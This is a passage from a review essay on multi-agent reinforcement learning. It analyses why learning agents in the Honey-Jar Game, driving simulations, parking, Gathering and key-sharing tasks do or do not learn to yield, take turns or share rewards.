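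*Temporal Fair Division* gives a different account of five agents. It simulates a group in which three or four agents go idle for good while the others rotate, and the simulation can match the learners' rotational periodicity if this pattern lasts for 90% to 95% of the run. But every episode in that simulation has a lone winner, so efficiency would be 1. The learners' actual efficiency was 0.457, which suggests collisions rather than idleness.

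### Changing the reward for ties

Shrinking the reward for a partial tie hardly reduced crowding at the goal, as it should have if agents were crowding there for that reward. With ten agents that saw only positions, cutting each tied agent's reward from 10 to 1 left CALT at 0.016. In a single contest, rushing never earns less than yielding under either rule, so there is no theoretical reason to expect a large change.

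Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried splitting the full reward equally among all the agents that arrive. CALT fell from 0.315 to 0.230 with two agents and by 9.8% with three, and did not change with ten. For pairs, this rule raises c from 0 to r/2, so collisions waste none of the reward. CALT should therefore drop for self-interested pairs, and the drop is little evidence either way on whether they could learn to yield when yielding would benefit the group.

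### Agents that see only positions cannot alternate

Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that the learners could have scored above chance, because perfect alternation is a deterministic policy that agents can represent with either kind of state. If they are right, a score below chance is more informative.

For agents that see only positions, this appears to be wrong, because once their tables are fixed and they stop exploring, every episode has the same outcome. If m agents arrive together each time, CALT is (n − m)/(n²(n − 1)), which is highest when m is 1. The best score such agents can get is therefore 1/n², the monopoly score, which is below the random baseline at every group size in the table.

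Further changes to the learners' tables are unlikely to make them take turns reaching the goal, because a win raises the winner's table entry for moving, which makes that learner more likely to move again.

Papadopoulos described part of this problem in the 2020 thesis that introduced the game, warning that without information about the last winners, all the agents may end up with similar policies that make coordination highly unlikely. The record of the last winner was meant to solve this. Yet *Temporal Fair Division* bases its main conclusions on agents without the record, because those agents have smaller tables.

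Agents with the record can represent rotation at any group size, because in a fixed order each one only has to know whether the agent before it won last time. Papadopoulos and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they suggest that a memory of one episode is too short for more than three agents. They are right that agents need some way to tell whose turn it is, but missing information can't be the explanation for these learners unless the code withheld it. In the Papadopoulos thesis, the printed code for agents with the record sets every flag to zero at the start of each episode, so the first move could not depend on who had won. The 2026 studies report a check of how their program encodes the record.

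With eight or ten agents, the record did raise the scores. *The Coordination Gap* says memory reduced the failure, but *Temporal Fair Division* suggests that agents with the record face so many different situations that they never encounter some of them in training, which makes their wins more irregular. The second explanation fits the numbers better. Ten agents with the record had an EALT of 0.166, just below the 0.183 of random agents, so they may have been playing more randomly.

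The number of situations depends on what the record contains. Ten agents have 1,024 possible arrangements before anyone reaches the goal. If the record names only a sole winner, it has 11 possible values, which makes about 11,000 situations, not many for 385,281 episodes. In the thesis, the record marks every agent that reached the goal, including those that tied, which makes about a million situations. The agents would have had little experience of most of them.

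### Yielding may never have earned any credit

An agent has no reason to use even a perfect record of the last winner unless a later win can raise the value of yielding now. Papadopoulos and colleagues' first explanation for the failure is that the later win is too far away.

The wait between wins can't be the problem, though. If ten agents took turns and each episode lasted two rounds, an agent would wait about 20 rounds for its next win. At a discount factor of 0.999, a reward of 100 that arrives 20 rounds later is still worth 98. In theory, agents could be far less patient than this and still sustain rotation.

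The obstacle is more likely the boundary between episodes. The authors say they used the standard Q-learning rule, which carries no value across that boundary. The code in the Papadopoulos thesis starts every table at zero and returns the agents to the start after each episode. No agent acts from a final state, so the entries for that state stay at zero and add nothing to the values of earlier states. A later win could affect the value of yielding only if the program linked each final state to the next start.

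It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the 2026 program had such a link, but an earlier version of *The Coordination Gap* describes the agents as treating each episode independently. If that is literally true, yielding to a rival that was about to win could never earn an agent any reward, however long it trained. The authors would then be right that the learners cannot connect losing now with winning later, but the cause would be the task's setup.

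Their other two explanations are harder to test with these data. One is that the agents may get locked into a poor pattern because they all learn at once and stop exploring at the same time. CALT rises early in training and then falls below the random baseline as exploration fades. But agents that see only positions would show the same fall for the simpler reason that they cannot alternate without randomness. Papadopoulos proposed having agents stop exploring at different times, which would test the idea directly. This might well prevent collisions, but the first agent to settle on rushing could become a monopolist.

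The remaining explanation is that each agent greedily pursues the full reward, so all of them lose. This fits the evidence for constant rushing among ten agents. But it mostly describes the dilemma and does little to explain why learners fail to resolve it, since people in the route game were more strongly tempted and most pairs still learned to alternate.

### How far the scores depend on exploration and on single runs

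The reported scores average over every episode, including the three quarters of training in which the agents were still exploring, so they don't measure the behaviour the agents finally learned. For example, a pure monopoly scores almost 0 on rotational periodicity, because the winner never waits and the loser never wins, yet the pairs that settled into one scored 0.606 over the whole run. For agents that end up rushing or in a monopoly, the averages make the final behaviour look better than it is.

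In earlier work on the same game, Papadopoulos and Sanchez-Fibla reported that five learners trained for 10,000 episodes scored the equivalent of about 3.3 perfectly alternating agents. In the 2026 study, five learners with the record scored the equivalent of only 1.25 after 31,839 episodes. The Papadopoulos thesis gave estimates higher than either, up to about 80% of perfect alternation, and concluded that cooperation was common in such settings.

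The contrast is likely because the earlier agents had not finished exploring. In the thesis code for runs of 10,000 episodes, the exploration rate ε starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.00004 per episode, so it is still 0.5 at the end. Agents that choose at random half the time can spread wins around, but they cannot keep to a rotation. The earlier studies also had no random baseline. The CALT score of five random agents converts to about 2.5 alternating agents, so much of the apparent success would have occurred by chance.

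The number of independent runs is also small. *Temporal Fair Division* mentions an average over "both random seeds" in one place, but elsewhere counts 20 runs for 20 combinations of group size, state and tie reward, or one run each. The runs with two agents are not even all independent. Two agents can't have a partial tie, so the game is the same under both tie rewards. The scores under the two agree to three decimal places, so the runs must have used the same random numbers.

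One or two runs show that constant rushing can happen, and similar results in larger groups make it unlikely to be a fluke. But so few runs can't establish how often pairs end in a monopoly rather than some other pattern. The Papadopoulos thesis itself cautions that a single experiment is not an indicative sample.

### Short runs and what longer ones might show

Pairs of agents have alternated in much longer runs, such as the coffee-shop games of more than 100,000 rounds that Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla describe. Their conditions on the learning rate and discount factor hold in the Honey-Jar settings, but the Honey-Jar pairs trained for only 1,000 episodes, with 250 left once exploration had almost stopped.

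The pairs' failure is therefore weak evidence that two learners could never alternate. But more training alone may not be enough. In the coffee-shop game, the agent that yielded still got the smaller prize, and the updates carried value from one round to the next. After 385,281 training episodes, the ten-agent groups that saw only positions still behaved as if they had learned only to rush.

Papadopoulos and colleagues used a single set of learning parameters, and they describe the result as a documented failure rather than a claim about tabular learning in general. They leave open whether learners that don't use tables would also fail. A more powerful learner wouldn't help if it saw the same positions at the start of every episode and received no credit for later wins.

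The experiments show that independent learners can compete so persistently for a reward only one of them can get that they earn less than agents moving at random. They do not yet show that learners with a fair chance to discover turn-taking would fail to do so. A fair test would need learners that remember the last winner, carry value from one contest to the next, and train for at least 100,000 episodes from several random seeds, and it would have to score them after exploration had stopped. A discount factor of 0.999 would give future rewards more than enough weight to sustain turn-taking, so a failure under those conditions would be much stronger evidence that the difficulty lies in learning alongside other learners.

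## Experiments with deep networks that compete for space or resources

Simulated robots and cars learn to give way when each keeps its own reward. In most of these experiments, an agent that gives way still reaches its own goal a little later, whereas an agent that yields in the Honey-Jar Game gets nothing. Agents were less cooperative in two games with scarcer goods, one in which cars wanted the same parking space and one in which agents wanted the same apples.

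All these learners use deep neural networks. A Q-learner with a table has to learn about each situation separately, whereas a network can apply what it has learned to similar situations.

### Two agents crossing a grid

Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two agents to cross a 64-by-64 grid. Each agent starts at one edge and has to reach the opposite edge. The agents start facing each other in one layout and have paths that cross at right angles in the other, with symmetric starting positions in both.

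An agent earns a reward when it reaches its target edge. It incurs a large penalty if it leaves the grid on the wrong side or collides with the other agent, and a collision also ends the episode. It also incurs a small penalty for each time step before it arrives, which favours short paths. Each agent sees the grid as an image that shows both agents' positions and the target edge. It sees several recent frames at once, so it can tell which way the other agent is moving. Each agent learns with a *deep Q-network*, which estimates Q-learning values with a neural network instead of a table.

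In both layouts, one agent learned to go straight to its target and the other learned to keep out of the way. The yielding agent stepped aside when they started face to face, and waited for the first to pass when their paths crossed at right angles. It still reached its own edge and collected its reward, minus the small penalties for the extra steps.

Reddi and Vinnicombe had thought a symmetric solution more natural, with both agents sharing equally the burden of avoiding each other. They attribute the asymmetry to which agent found the reward first. That agent refined its route into a straight line, and the other then had to learn a route around it.

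Their payoffs show why yielding emerges. They write r_s for the reward for going straight and arriving safely, r_a for the reward for avoiding the other agent, and r_d for a collision, with r_s > r_a > r_d:

| | B goes straight | B avoids |
|---|---|---|
| A goes straight | r_d, r_d | r_s, r_a |
| A avoids | r_a, r_s | r_a, r_a |

Avoiding earns r_a instead of r_d when the other agent goes straight. The learner gets this benefit in the same episode, so it doesn't need a later contest or a partner that returns the favour. Going straight earns r_s instead of r_a when the other agent avoids. Once the agents have opposite roles, neither gains by switching. Mutual avoidance isn't stable, because either agent could gain by going straight.

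Subtracting r_a from every payoff leaves the incentives unchanged and gives the payoff matrix of the contest for the goal. Yielding is then worth 0, a collision is worth r_d − r_a, which is negative, and rushing alone is worth r_s − r_a. The agents are competing for an exclusive reward, which is only the time saved by going first.

Suppose r_s is 95, r_a is 90 and r_d is −100. An agent then does better by avoiding if the other goes straight more than about 2.6% of the time. A small head start can therefore settle the roles. Once one agent goes straight even occasionally, the other learns to avoid, which makes going straight safer for the first.

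The same rewards also explain why the yielding stays one-sided. Fixed roles and turn-taking both earn the pair 185 per episode, so rotation wouldn't increase the total. The agent that goes straight would lose an average of 2.5 per episode by taking turns. The agent that avoids would gain 2.5, but it can only push for turn-taking by going straight into its rival, which reduces its reward by 190 each time. One agent therefore always goes first, though the inequality is mild because the agent that yields still gets 90.

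Reddi and Vinnicombe's paper is short and doesn't give the sizes of the rewards, the number of training runs, how many runs ended in this pattern or how often the trained agents still collided, so it is hard to judge how reliable the result is. They also don't test their explanation of the roles. They could do so by training one agent for a while before adding the other and checking whether the first always goes straight.

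### Cars trained against copies of themselves

Studies of simulated driving provide the measured rates that the grid experiment lacks. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how researchers often model two cars at an intersection without signals as a game of Chicken. A car that yields can drive on once the other has passed.

The largest experiments use *self-play*, in which a single policy controls every car. Each car earns its own reward, but one network learns from the experience of all of them, so the cars are not strictly independent learners. No car can become a permanent monopolist either, because the same network controls both the cars that yield and the cars that go first. Which car yields can depend only on the situation, settings that differ between cars, or chance.

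In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a driving policy at Apple over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Up to 150 road users shared each simulated world. Each earned rewards for reaching its goal and staying in its lane, and penalties for collisions, harsh acceleration and running red lights or stop signs. The weights on these rewards varied at random between road users, so some drove cautiously and others would run red lights. Each road user could observe the others' positions and speeds, but not their goals or weights.

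To test merging, the researchers blocked all but one lane of a highway, so that the cars had to go through one at a time. How well they managed depended on how long the policy had trained:

| Training steps | What happened at the bottleneck |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Cars left their lanes and crashed |
| 1 billion | Cars avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through |
| 5 billion | Cars began to merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually failed |
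| 10 billion | Cars in the leftmost lane sometimes got through |
| 100 billion | Every car reliably got through without incident |

The policy learned to avoid collisions long before it learned to merge. At a billion steps, most lanes were stuck, which collision counts alone would not have revealed. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues don't report which cars waited for which, so we know that the cars solved the problem but not how they shared the delay. In long simulations with the weights set to favour safety, cars drove an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

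These cars may have been taught to give way, because stop signs are partly instructions to yield. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) point out that the earlier paper makes conflicting claims about its rewards at stop lines. Their own experiment avoids this ambiguity. They trained cars on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu, with no reward for yielding and no penalty for crossing a stop line. Each car received 0.25 for every waypoint it reached and lost up to 1 for a collision, with larger penalties at higher speeds.

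The researchers then staged 63 conflicts in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. None of the pairs collided, so one car gave way every time. The car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases and the car on the side road in 41%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Hiding the stop lines changed only one of the 63 outcomes. The cars had learned to yield, but they had not learned the human rule that the car at the stop line should give way.

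They treated pedestrians in much the same way. If a pedestrian was already crossing, the car let them pass in 85% of cases, usually by driving behind them. If the pedestrian was waiting at the kerb and not yet in its path, the car had little to gain from stopping and did so in only 39% of cases.

Without a rule, both sides can also end up waiting. On the driving benchmark CARLA, the trained car got stuck in 17% of scenarios. One of the two causes was a stand-off, in which the car pulled out to pass another vehicle and met oncoming traffic. Both cars braked in time to avoid a crash, but then neither moved to clear the way. CARLA's own software controlled the oncoming car, so the stand-offs were not between two copies of the trained policy.

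Cars that have only met copies of themselves may also expect others to make room. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained cars with a reward of 1 for reaching their destination and a penalty of 1 for colliding or leaving the road. They tested the cars among copies and then among recordings of human drivers, which follow a fixed path and can't react. They also trained versions that were penalised for straying too far from a model of human driving:

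| Human driving data used | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded drivers | Collisions the car caused, among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

In one example, the car trained without human data drives through a narrow gap, while a car trained with the data waits for the others to pass. The car caused two thirds fewer collisions when trained with half an hour of human data. Some of the waiting comes from imitating people, however, so only the first row is evidence about yielding learned from rewards alone.

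In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (2025), self-interested driving agents reached collectively rational outcomes with a simple reward design and no system-wide objective. This is less surprising than it would be in a contest with one winner, because giving way on a road often benefits the driver who does it.

### Finding out that yielding works

Agents may take a long time to learn to yield even when yielding benefits them, especially in narrow corridors. *ReCoDe* (2025) includes a task in which two teams start at opposite ends of a hallway and have to swap places, so each agent must learn when to let others through. An agent that yields can still reach the far end, but most of the agents' early moves end in collisions, and learners that rely on rewards alone progress very slowly.

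A reward for getting closer to the goal can make this worse. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) describes eight agents, four on each side of a corridor, that receive more reward the nearer they are to the opposite end. To avoid a collision, an agent at the entrance has to back off or go around, which temporarily lowers its reward. Agents that only pursued their goals collided more and brought the group to a standstill. The paper proposes adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states and suppressing that bonus when it leads agents away from the task. At the bottleneck, the bonus led an agent to take a detour that temporarily lowered its reward.

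That task is cooperative, so it is only indirect evidence about self-interested agents. Still, it helps explain why merging took much more training than avoiding crashes. A car that brakes before a collision benefits within a second or two, but a car that lets others merge may benefit only after several have merged.

### Cars that want the same parking space

A parking space is closer to an exclusive reward than a junction is, since only one car can have it. In *Multi-Agent Car Parking using Reinforcement Learning*, Tanner (2022) trained groups of up to seven simulated cars, each earning its own rewards. The cars could choose a target space and change it while driving. A car that gave up its target lost time and possibly a better spot, but could still park elsewhere.

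Tanner defined several rules for giving way. Under the simplest, a car should abandon its target if a nearby car is heading for the same space and is closer to it. Tanner measured how often cars changed their target when a rule required it, while varying a penalty for keeping the target from 0 to 0.2. With no penalty, the cars didn't learn to follow any of the rules. With larger penalties, they followed the rules more often.

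With seven cars, at least 99.5% of attempts to park succeeded. The cars learned to keep out of one another's way while moving, but not to give up a space to a rival that would reach it sooner.

The comparison put giving way at a disadvantage, though. The rewards penalised a car for dropping its target and for driving around without one, while keeping a target carried no penalty. In the main experiments, each car could see only the nearest space, so a car that gave up its target could see no other. A fairer test would remove the penalty for changing targets and show each car several free spaces. But Tanner found that the cars needed a small penalty for changing targets to learn to park well, and that showing them more spaces lowered their success rate.

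As Tanner raised the penalty under the broadest rule, the cars spent more time driving towards a space without a declared target. Tanner calls this selfish, since other cars couldn't tell where such a car was going. A simpler explanation is that the penalty applied only to cars that kept a declared target, so a car could avoid it by declaring late.

### Removing the rival instead of yielding

In the games so far, an agent could get rid of a competitor only through a crash that reduced its own reward. Leibo and colleagues gave agents another way in Gathering, a game from 2017. Two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and every apple grows back after a fixed time. Either agent can fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing the beam earns no reward itself, so the only reason to use it is to collect apples without competition.

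After 40 million training steps, agents used the beam most when apples grew back slowly and a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful or removal was brief. An agent that yields an apple can still collect the next one, so it doesn't lose everything. But it gains nothing by yielding, whereas removing the rival gives it the whole supply for a time.

Leibo and colleagues matched peaceful policies against aggressive ones and calculated the average rewards. In most cases that met the definition of a social dilemma, the payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma. An aggressive agent did best against a peaceful one, which never got time alone with the apples. When both were aggressive, they took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples without either ever yielding.

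In Gathering, agents with a higher discount factor fired the beam more often, because the benefit of firing comes later, when the rival is gone. These patient agents learned to attack unless apples were very abundant, in which case a single agent couldn't have collected them all anyway. In the theory of repeated contests, by contrast, a high weight on future rewards helps to sustain alternation. Patience favours whichever strategy brings more reward later, which need not be a cooperative one.

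Agents with larger networks were also more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, so smaller networks were less able to do it. More capable learners may therefore yield less if the extra capability makes it easier to exclude a rival.

### What makes yielding pay

In the crossing game, agents learn to yield because yielding earns more reward than colliding. This can happen because collisions reduce reward or because an agent that yields still has a goal to reach. Each of these conditions makes the other less necessary. If agents also differ in some way, the difference can determine which of them yields.

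Sisask and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of costly collisions. In their simulation, each car had a random penalty weight between 0 and 1, which the policy took into account. Late in training, pairs in which both weights were below 0.1 made up only 1% of all pairs but had 8% of the collisions. At least one car with a weight below 0.1 was involved in 49% of collisions, whereas random pairing would put one in only 19% of pairs. Because the weights were random, the penalty probably caused the difference. The figures also suggest that a car with a higher weight can't fully compensate for one with a low weight. However, they cover every kind of collision, including some unrelated to yielding.

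Nobody has directly tested whether the goal has to remain available. The best indication comes from *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025). Its simulated cars earned a reward of 1 for reaching a destination within nine seconds and lost 0.75 for each collision. In 10,000 traffic scenes not used in training, 99.8% of cars arrived and 0.44% collided, though these figures include many cars that hardly had to move. Collision rates were high in scenes where one car had to let another pass. They were also higher when destinations were far away, because cars short of time tried to squeeze past others.

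The rewards explain why a deadline has this effect. One second is ten steps in this simulation, so with a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a one-second wait would lower the value of arriving by about 0.1. Waiting would then be worthwhile if driving on carried more than about a 13% risk of a collision. But a car that misses the deadline by waiting loses the full reward of 1. Cars could continue after a crash, so a car that collided once and still arrived would receive 0.25, compared with 0 for one that waited too long. The evidence fits this reasoning but doesn't prove it, because longer trips also give cars more chances to collide.

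The payoff matrix for a negative c implies that agents can learn to yield even when the goal won't be available afterward. Reddi and Vinnicombe's grid would be a good test of this. If only the first agent to cross earned the reward and the penalty for collisions stayed the same, one agent should still learn to keep out of the way, even though it would gain nothing by crossing later.

The claim that agents need to differ is also mostly an inference. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, cite reports of driverless cars from the same company blocking one another at narrow intersections and in car parks. They argue that cars running identical strategies cannot take different roles in a symmetric encounter. But policies that choose actions partly by chance, like those in some of the self-play experiments, can end up in different roles,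 though perhaps only after a delay. Qi and colleagues propose that each car keep both options open and respond to small signs of what the other will do. Their method is a designed planning strategy, so it doesn't show that learners would discover this on their own.

The kind of difference between agents also affects which of them loses out by yielding. On the grid, the agents differed because of their training histories, and the same agent gave way every time. On the road, the difference can be as small as which car is nearer the junction. This changes from one encounter to the next, so a driver that waits at one junction may go first at another, which would spread the delays without anyone keeping track of turns. None of the driving studies measured how evenly the delays were spread.

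## Experiments in which rewards are shared

In the experiments on driving and crossing a grid, agents yielded because it served their own reward. Sharing gives them another reason to yield, since an agent that does so also gains when its rival succeeds. In theory, a share of c/r is enough to make yielding to a rushing rival worthwhile. Several experiments are relevant to whether learners respond to that incentive, but most measure the group's reward, which can rise under sharing even if no agent gives up a goal it could have reached.

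### Pursuers that share a capture

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (2021) compares individual and mutual reward in a chase, where three simulated pursuers try to catch an evader that heads for the widest gap between them. Grupen (2023) reports the same experiment in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*. Under individual reward, a pursuer was rewarded only for its own captures. Under mutual reward, each pursuer received the sum of all three pursuers' rewards, so a capture by one rewarded all three. Each pursuer had its own network, which was trained for 125,000 episodes while the pursuer's speed fell from 1.2 to 0.4 times the evader's.

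The results under individual and mutual reward diverged once the pursuers were no faster than the evader and could no longer catch it by running straight at it. At that speed and below, the success rate under individual reward dropped quickly, and the pursuers did no better than if each had just chased the evader. Under mutual reward, the pursuers maintained their success rate until they were only half as fast as the evader.

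However, mutual reward changes two things at once. It gives pursuers a reason to help one another, and it means all three pursuers, instead of just one, learn from every capture. When captures are rare, the extra feedback alone could improve learning.

The successful pursuers divided the work, with two driving the evader towards the third. At equal speeds, the same pursuer made most of the captures. The helpers left the capture to another agent, which resembles yielding, but they gave up very little because a slow pursuer has little chance of catching the evader alone. The study didn't record whether a pursuer ever held back from a capture it could have made. It is therefore better evidence that sharing leads to a division of labour than that it leads to yielding.

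Fixed roles are expected under a team reward, because it gives agents no reason to rotate. Grupen tried to spread the captures by giving all three pursuers identical networks. This worked at equal speeds, but the success rate fell steeply once the pursuers were slower than 0.9 times the evader's speed. Grupen argues that identical networks prevent the pursuers from taking different roles. That seems too strong, because identical networks can still act differently from different positions, as the self-play cars did. The result shows that fixed roles helped these pursuers, but it does not show that rotating roles must fail.

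A milder version let the networks differ but penalised pursuers for choosing different headings. A moderate penalty made the captures more even, and performance dropped little until the pursuers' speed fell to about 0.8. An even split doesn't show that the pursuers took turns, since the fairness measure doesn't depend on the order of the captures.

### How much an agent must care to return a key

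In *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), handing something over carries an explicit penalty. Two agents enter a grid world to make a box. Each needs wood, a hammer and a key to the factory, but there is only one key. An agent loses 1 point per step until it leaves, and a partner that can't get the key never finishes and loses about 100 more points.

One agent learns, and it adds its partner's reward, multiplied by a weight, to its own. The best policy depends on the weight:

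| Weight on the partner's reward | What the learner does | Learner's reward | Partner's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the partner use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Each threshold is the learner's loss divided by the partner's gain. When the learner returns the key, it loses 1 point and the partner gains 90, so returning it is worthwhile at any weight above 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the partner go first takes another 8 points from the learner and gives the partner 8, so it is worthwhile only if the weight exceeds 1.

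In the contest for the goal with r = 100 and c = 20, the corresponding weight is 0.25. By this measure, returning a key after using it requires less than a twentieth as much concern for others as yielding the goal. The third row is closer to yielding because the learner gives up its place in the queue, but it still gets to make its box, and the total doesn't change.

These figures show what is optimal against one particular partner, which follows a fixed policy. It takes the key if it can, waits if it can't, and always returns the key after making its box, so the learner can let it go first without risking the key. If the partner left with the key instead, the learner would lose a lot by letting it go first. If two learners both had weights above 1, each might wait for the other to go first, and the experiment doesn't show how they would resolve this.

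In another version, the second agent enters only after the first has left. As the weight on the second agent's reward increased, the first agent went from returning the key to leaving it near the second agent's entrance and carrying extra wood to the factory. The agents' combined reward was highest at an intermediate weight. At higher weights, the first agent lost at least as much reward by helping as the second gained.

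### Two learners and one key

Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, remove the helpful partner and have both agents learn. Each agent has its own locked door, and a single key opens both. An agent sees only the nine squares around it and can move, turn, pick up the key, drop it or open its door. An agent that finds the key on the floor can't tell whether its partner has already used it, so Malenfant and Richards call dropping the key a hidden gift.

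Malenfant and Richards give an agent 0.5 for opening its own door and give each agent another 1.0 when both doors are open. An agent that opens its door and keeps the key ends the episode with 0.5. If it drops the key and its partner uses the key, both end with 1.5. Once an agent's own door is open, dropping the key does not reduce its reward, so there is no social dilemma at this point, and a self-interested agent that understood the task would drop the key.

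Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms:

- Two trained each agent independently. One was a basic policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. The other was IPPO, which also limits how far each update can change a policy.
- MAPPO and COMA used information about all the agents during training to judge each agent's actions.
- VDN, QMIX and QTRAN combined the agents' value estimates into an estimate for the group.
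- MAVEN was designed to explore more effectively, and SAF let the agents communicate.

All the algorithms had a form of memory within an episode. Each ran ten times, with 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the task.

After training with any of the algorithms, agents opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random, which succeeded in fewer than one episode in ten. Agents trained with MAPPO, IPPO and SAF still learned to open their own doors, so they earned more total reward than random agents. Those trained with COMA, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN dropped the key less often than random agents and did not learn to open even their own doors. Malenfant and Richards suspect that when agents share value estimates, the experience of the agent without the key drowns out the useful signal.

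This tests handing over more directly than the chase does, because the second door can't open unless the key passes from one agent to another. A low score alone doesn't show which step failed, but the agents either almost never dropped the key or showed no sign of learning to drop it.

### Why a shared bonus was not enough

The bonus made dropping the key worthwhile only if the partner could then find the key, reach its door and open it, which the partner can rarely do early in training. If the partner uses a dropped key one time in twenty, dropping the key after opening the door is worth an average of 0.05, while dropping it too early risks the agent's own reward of 0.5. The agent can easily learn to keep the key before it learns when to drop it. Malenfant and Richards point to the same conflict, in which an agent has to learn to find and hold the key for one reward and leave it alone for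 the other.

This problem did not arise in *Be Considerate* because the partner already knew how to use the key. The size of the incentive is therefore only part of the explanation. In the hidden-gifts task, dropping the key carries no penalty and the bonus is twice the individual reward, yet the learners did worse than chance.

Malenfant and Richards first checked whether the agents lacked information about the task. They retested four of the algorithms, this time telling each agent whether its own door was open and whether it was holding the key. All four still opened both doors less often than random agents.

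They then gave each agent a record of its own last action. With this record and its memory, an agent that had dropped the key could connect that action with a bonus many steps later. Agents trained with the basic policy-gradient method now did much better than random agents. The other algorithms they tested, including the more elaborate ones designed for cooperation, did not improve.

An agent here therefore needs to remember its own gift so that it can learn that the gift was useful, whereas agents in the Honey-Jar Game need memory to tell whose turn it is. The bonus also arrives in the same episode as the gift, while an agent that yields an exclusive reward would be rewarded by a later win.

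### Correcting for a partner that is learning

The policy-gradient agents' success still varied a lot. Malenfant and Richards trace this to the bonus, which depends on what the partner does after receiving the key, and the partner's policy keeps changing. The standard update for agent j follows the average of

∇ⱼ log πⱼ(a | o) · Q(o, a)

where πⱼ(a | o) is the probability that the agent takes action a when it observes o, Q is the estimated value of doing so, and ∇ⱼ is the gradient with respect to the agent's own network parameters. The correction adds a second term:

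∇ⱼ∇ᵢ J · Ψ

J is the expected bonus, and ∇ⱼ∇ᵢ describes how the effect of the partner's learning on the bonus changes with agent j's own parameters. Ψ divides this by the expected logarithm of the probability of the final action. A simpler version, called self-correction, uses the agent's own policy in place of the partner's, so the agent doesn't need access to the partner's network.

In longer runs where the policy-gradient agents had a record of their last action, they reached a fairly high success rate with or without self-correction. Self-correction mainly made their success more consistent, giving the lowest variance of the versions tested. Rewarding agents for keeping their choices varied didn't have this effect. Two versions of LOLA, an earlier method in which agents anticipate how a partner will learn, reached a similar typical success rate but were less stable.

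The correction requires agents to know which part of their reward is individual and which is collective. Its derivation also assumes that an episode has succeeded and that the effects of the two policies are independent. Independence is doubtful when each agent's success depends on the other. The measured fall in variance is therefore better evidence for the method than the derivation.

Even the successful agents gave up little by dropping the key, because each had already opened its own door. Their success shows that independent learners can learn to hand over something they no longer need, but not that they would give up a reward they could still win.

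### Sharing that the agents choose

In these experiments, the designers fixed how much each agent gained from the other's success. Agents can also adjust their own sharing weights, as in the methods of Yi and colleagues and of Gemp and colleagues, or transfer reward directly to one another. Most methods of this kind date from before 2025 and were designed mainly to raise cooperation in general rather than to get agents to yield.

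The simplest approach, gifting, adds an action that lets an agent send some reward to another. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, cite earlier work in which gifts improved cooperation during some phases of training. They argue that ordinary learners will struggle to use gifts well, because a gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after many updates, usually spread over several episodes. The giver loses reward immediately and sees no benefit before the episode ends. An agent that yields an exclusive reward in the hope of a later turn faces the same difficulty.

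Their own method, called LIO, makes each agent take account of how its gifts affect the others' learning:

1. The agents play an episode, giving and receiving gifts.
2. Each agent updates its policy using its own reward plus the gifts it received.
3. The agents play again with their updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its gifts to increase its own reward in the second episode, minus the cost of the gifts it gave in the first.

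Yang and colleagues test this in a game called Escape Room. In the two-agent version, one agent has to pull a lever, which lowers its reward by 1, so that the other can leave through a door and collect 10. Neither agent has an incentive to pull the lever, and ordinary independent learners never earn a positive reward. If the agent at the door gives 2 of its reward to the other, it ends up with 8 and the other with 1. LIO agents consistently reached the best possible total of 9.

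Escape Room is one of the closest settings to a contest in which only one agent can be rewarded, because the agent at the lever gives up the prize and relies on the other for compensation. However, no agent in Escape Room can collect the prize unless another pulls the lever, whereas an agent in the contest can reach the goal without help if its rival is slow. LIO also requires the agent giving the reward to know or estimate how the recipient learns.

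*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways for agents to exchange reward. In market-based methods, pairs of agents make agreements. In MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. For a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, a token has to be worth at least 1 to support cooperation. If every payoff were ten times as large, the token would have to be worth at least 10. LIO agents learn how large their gifts should be, but they too cooperated less after Altmann and colleagues rescaled the payoffs.

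To avoid this dependence on scale, Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, in which agents exchange differences in reward. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to the others. Each of them subtracts the reported reward from its own recent average and sends back the result. With two agents, the one that reported adds this difference to its reward, and the other subtracts it from its own. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that exploits its partner effectively swaps rewards with it, so exploitation is no longer to its advantage. Altmann and colleagues prove that this gives agents an incentive to cooperate in any prisoner's dilemma, whatever the scale of the payoffs.

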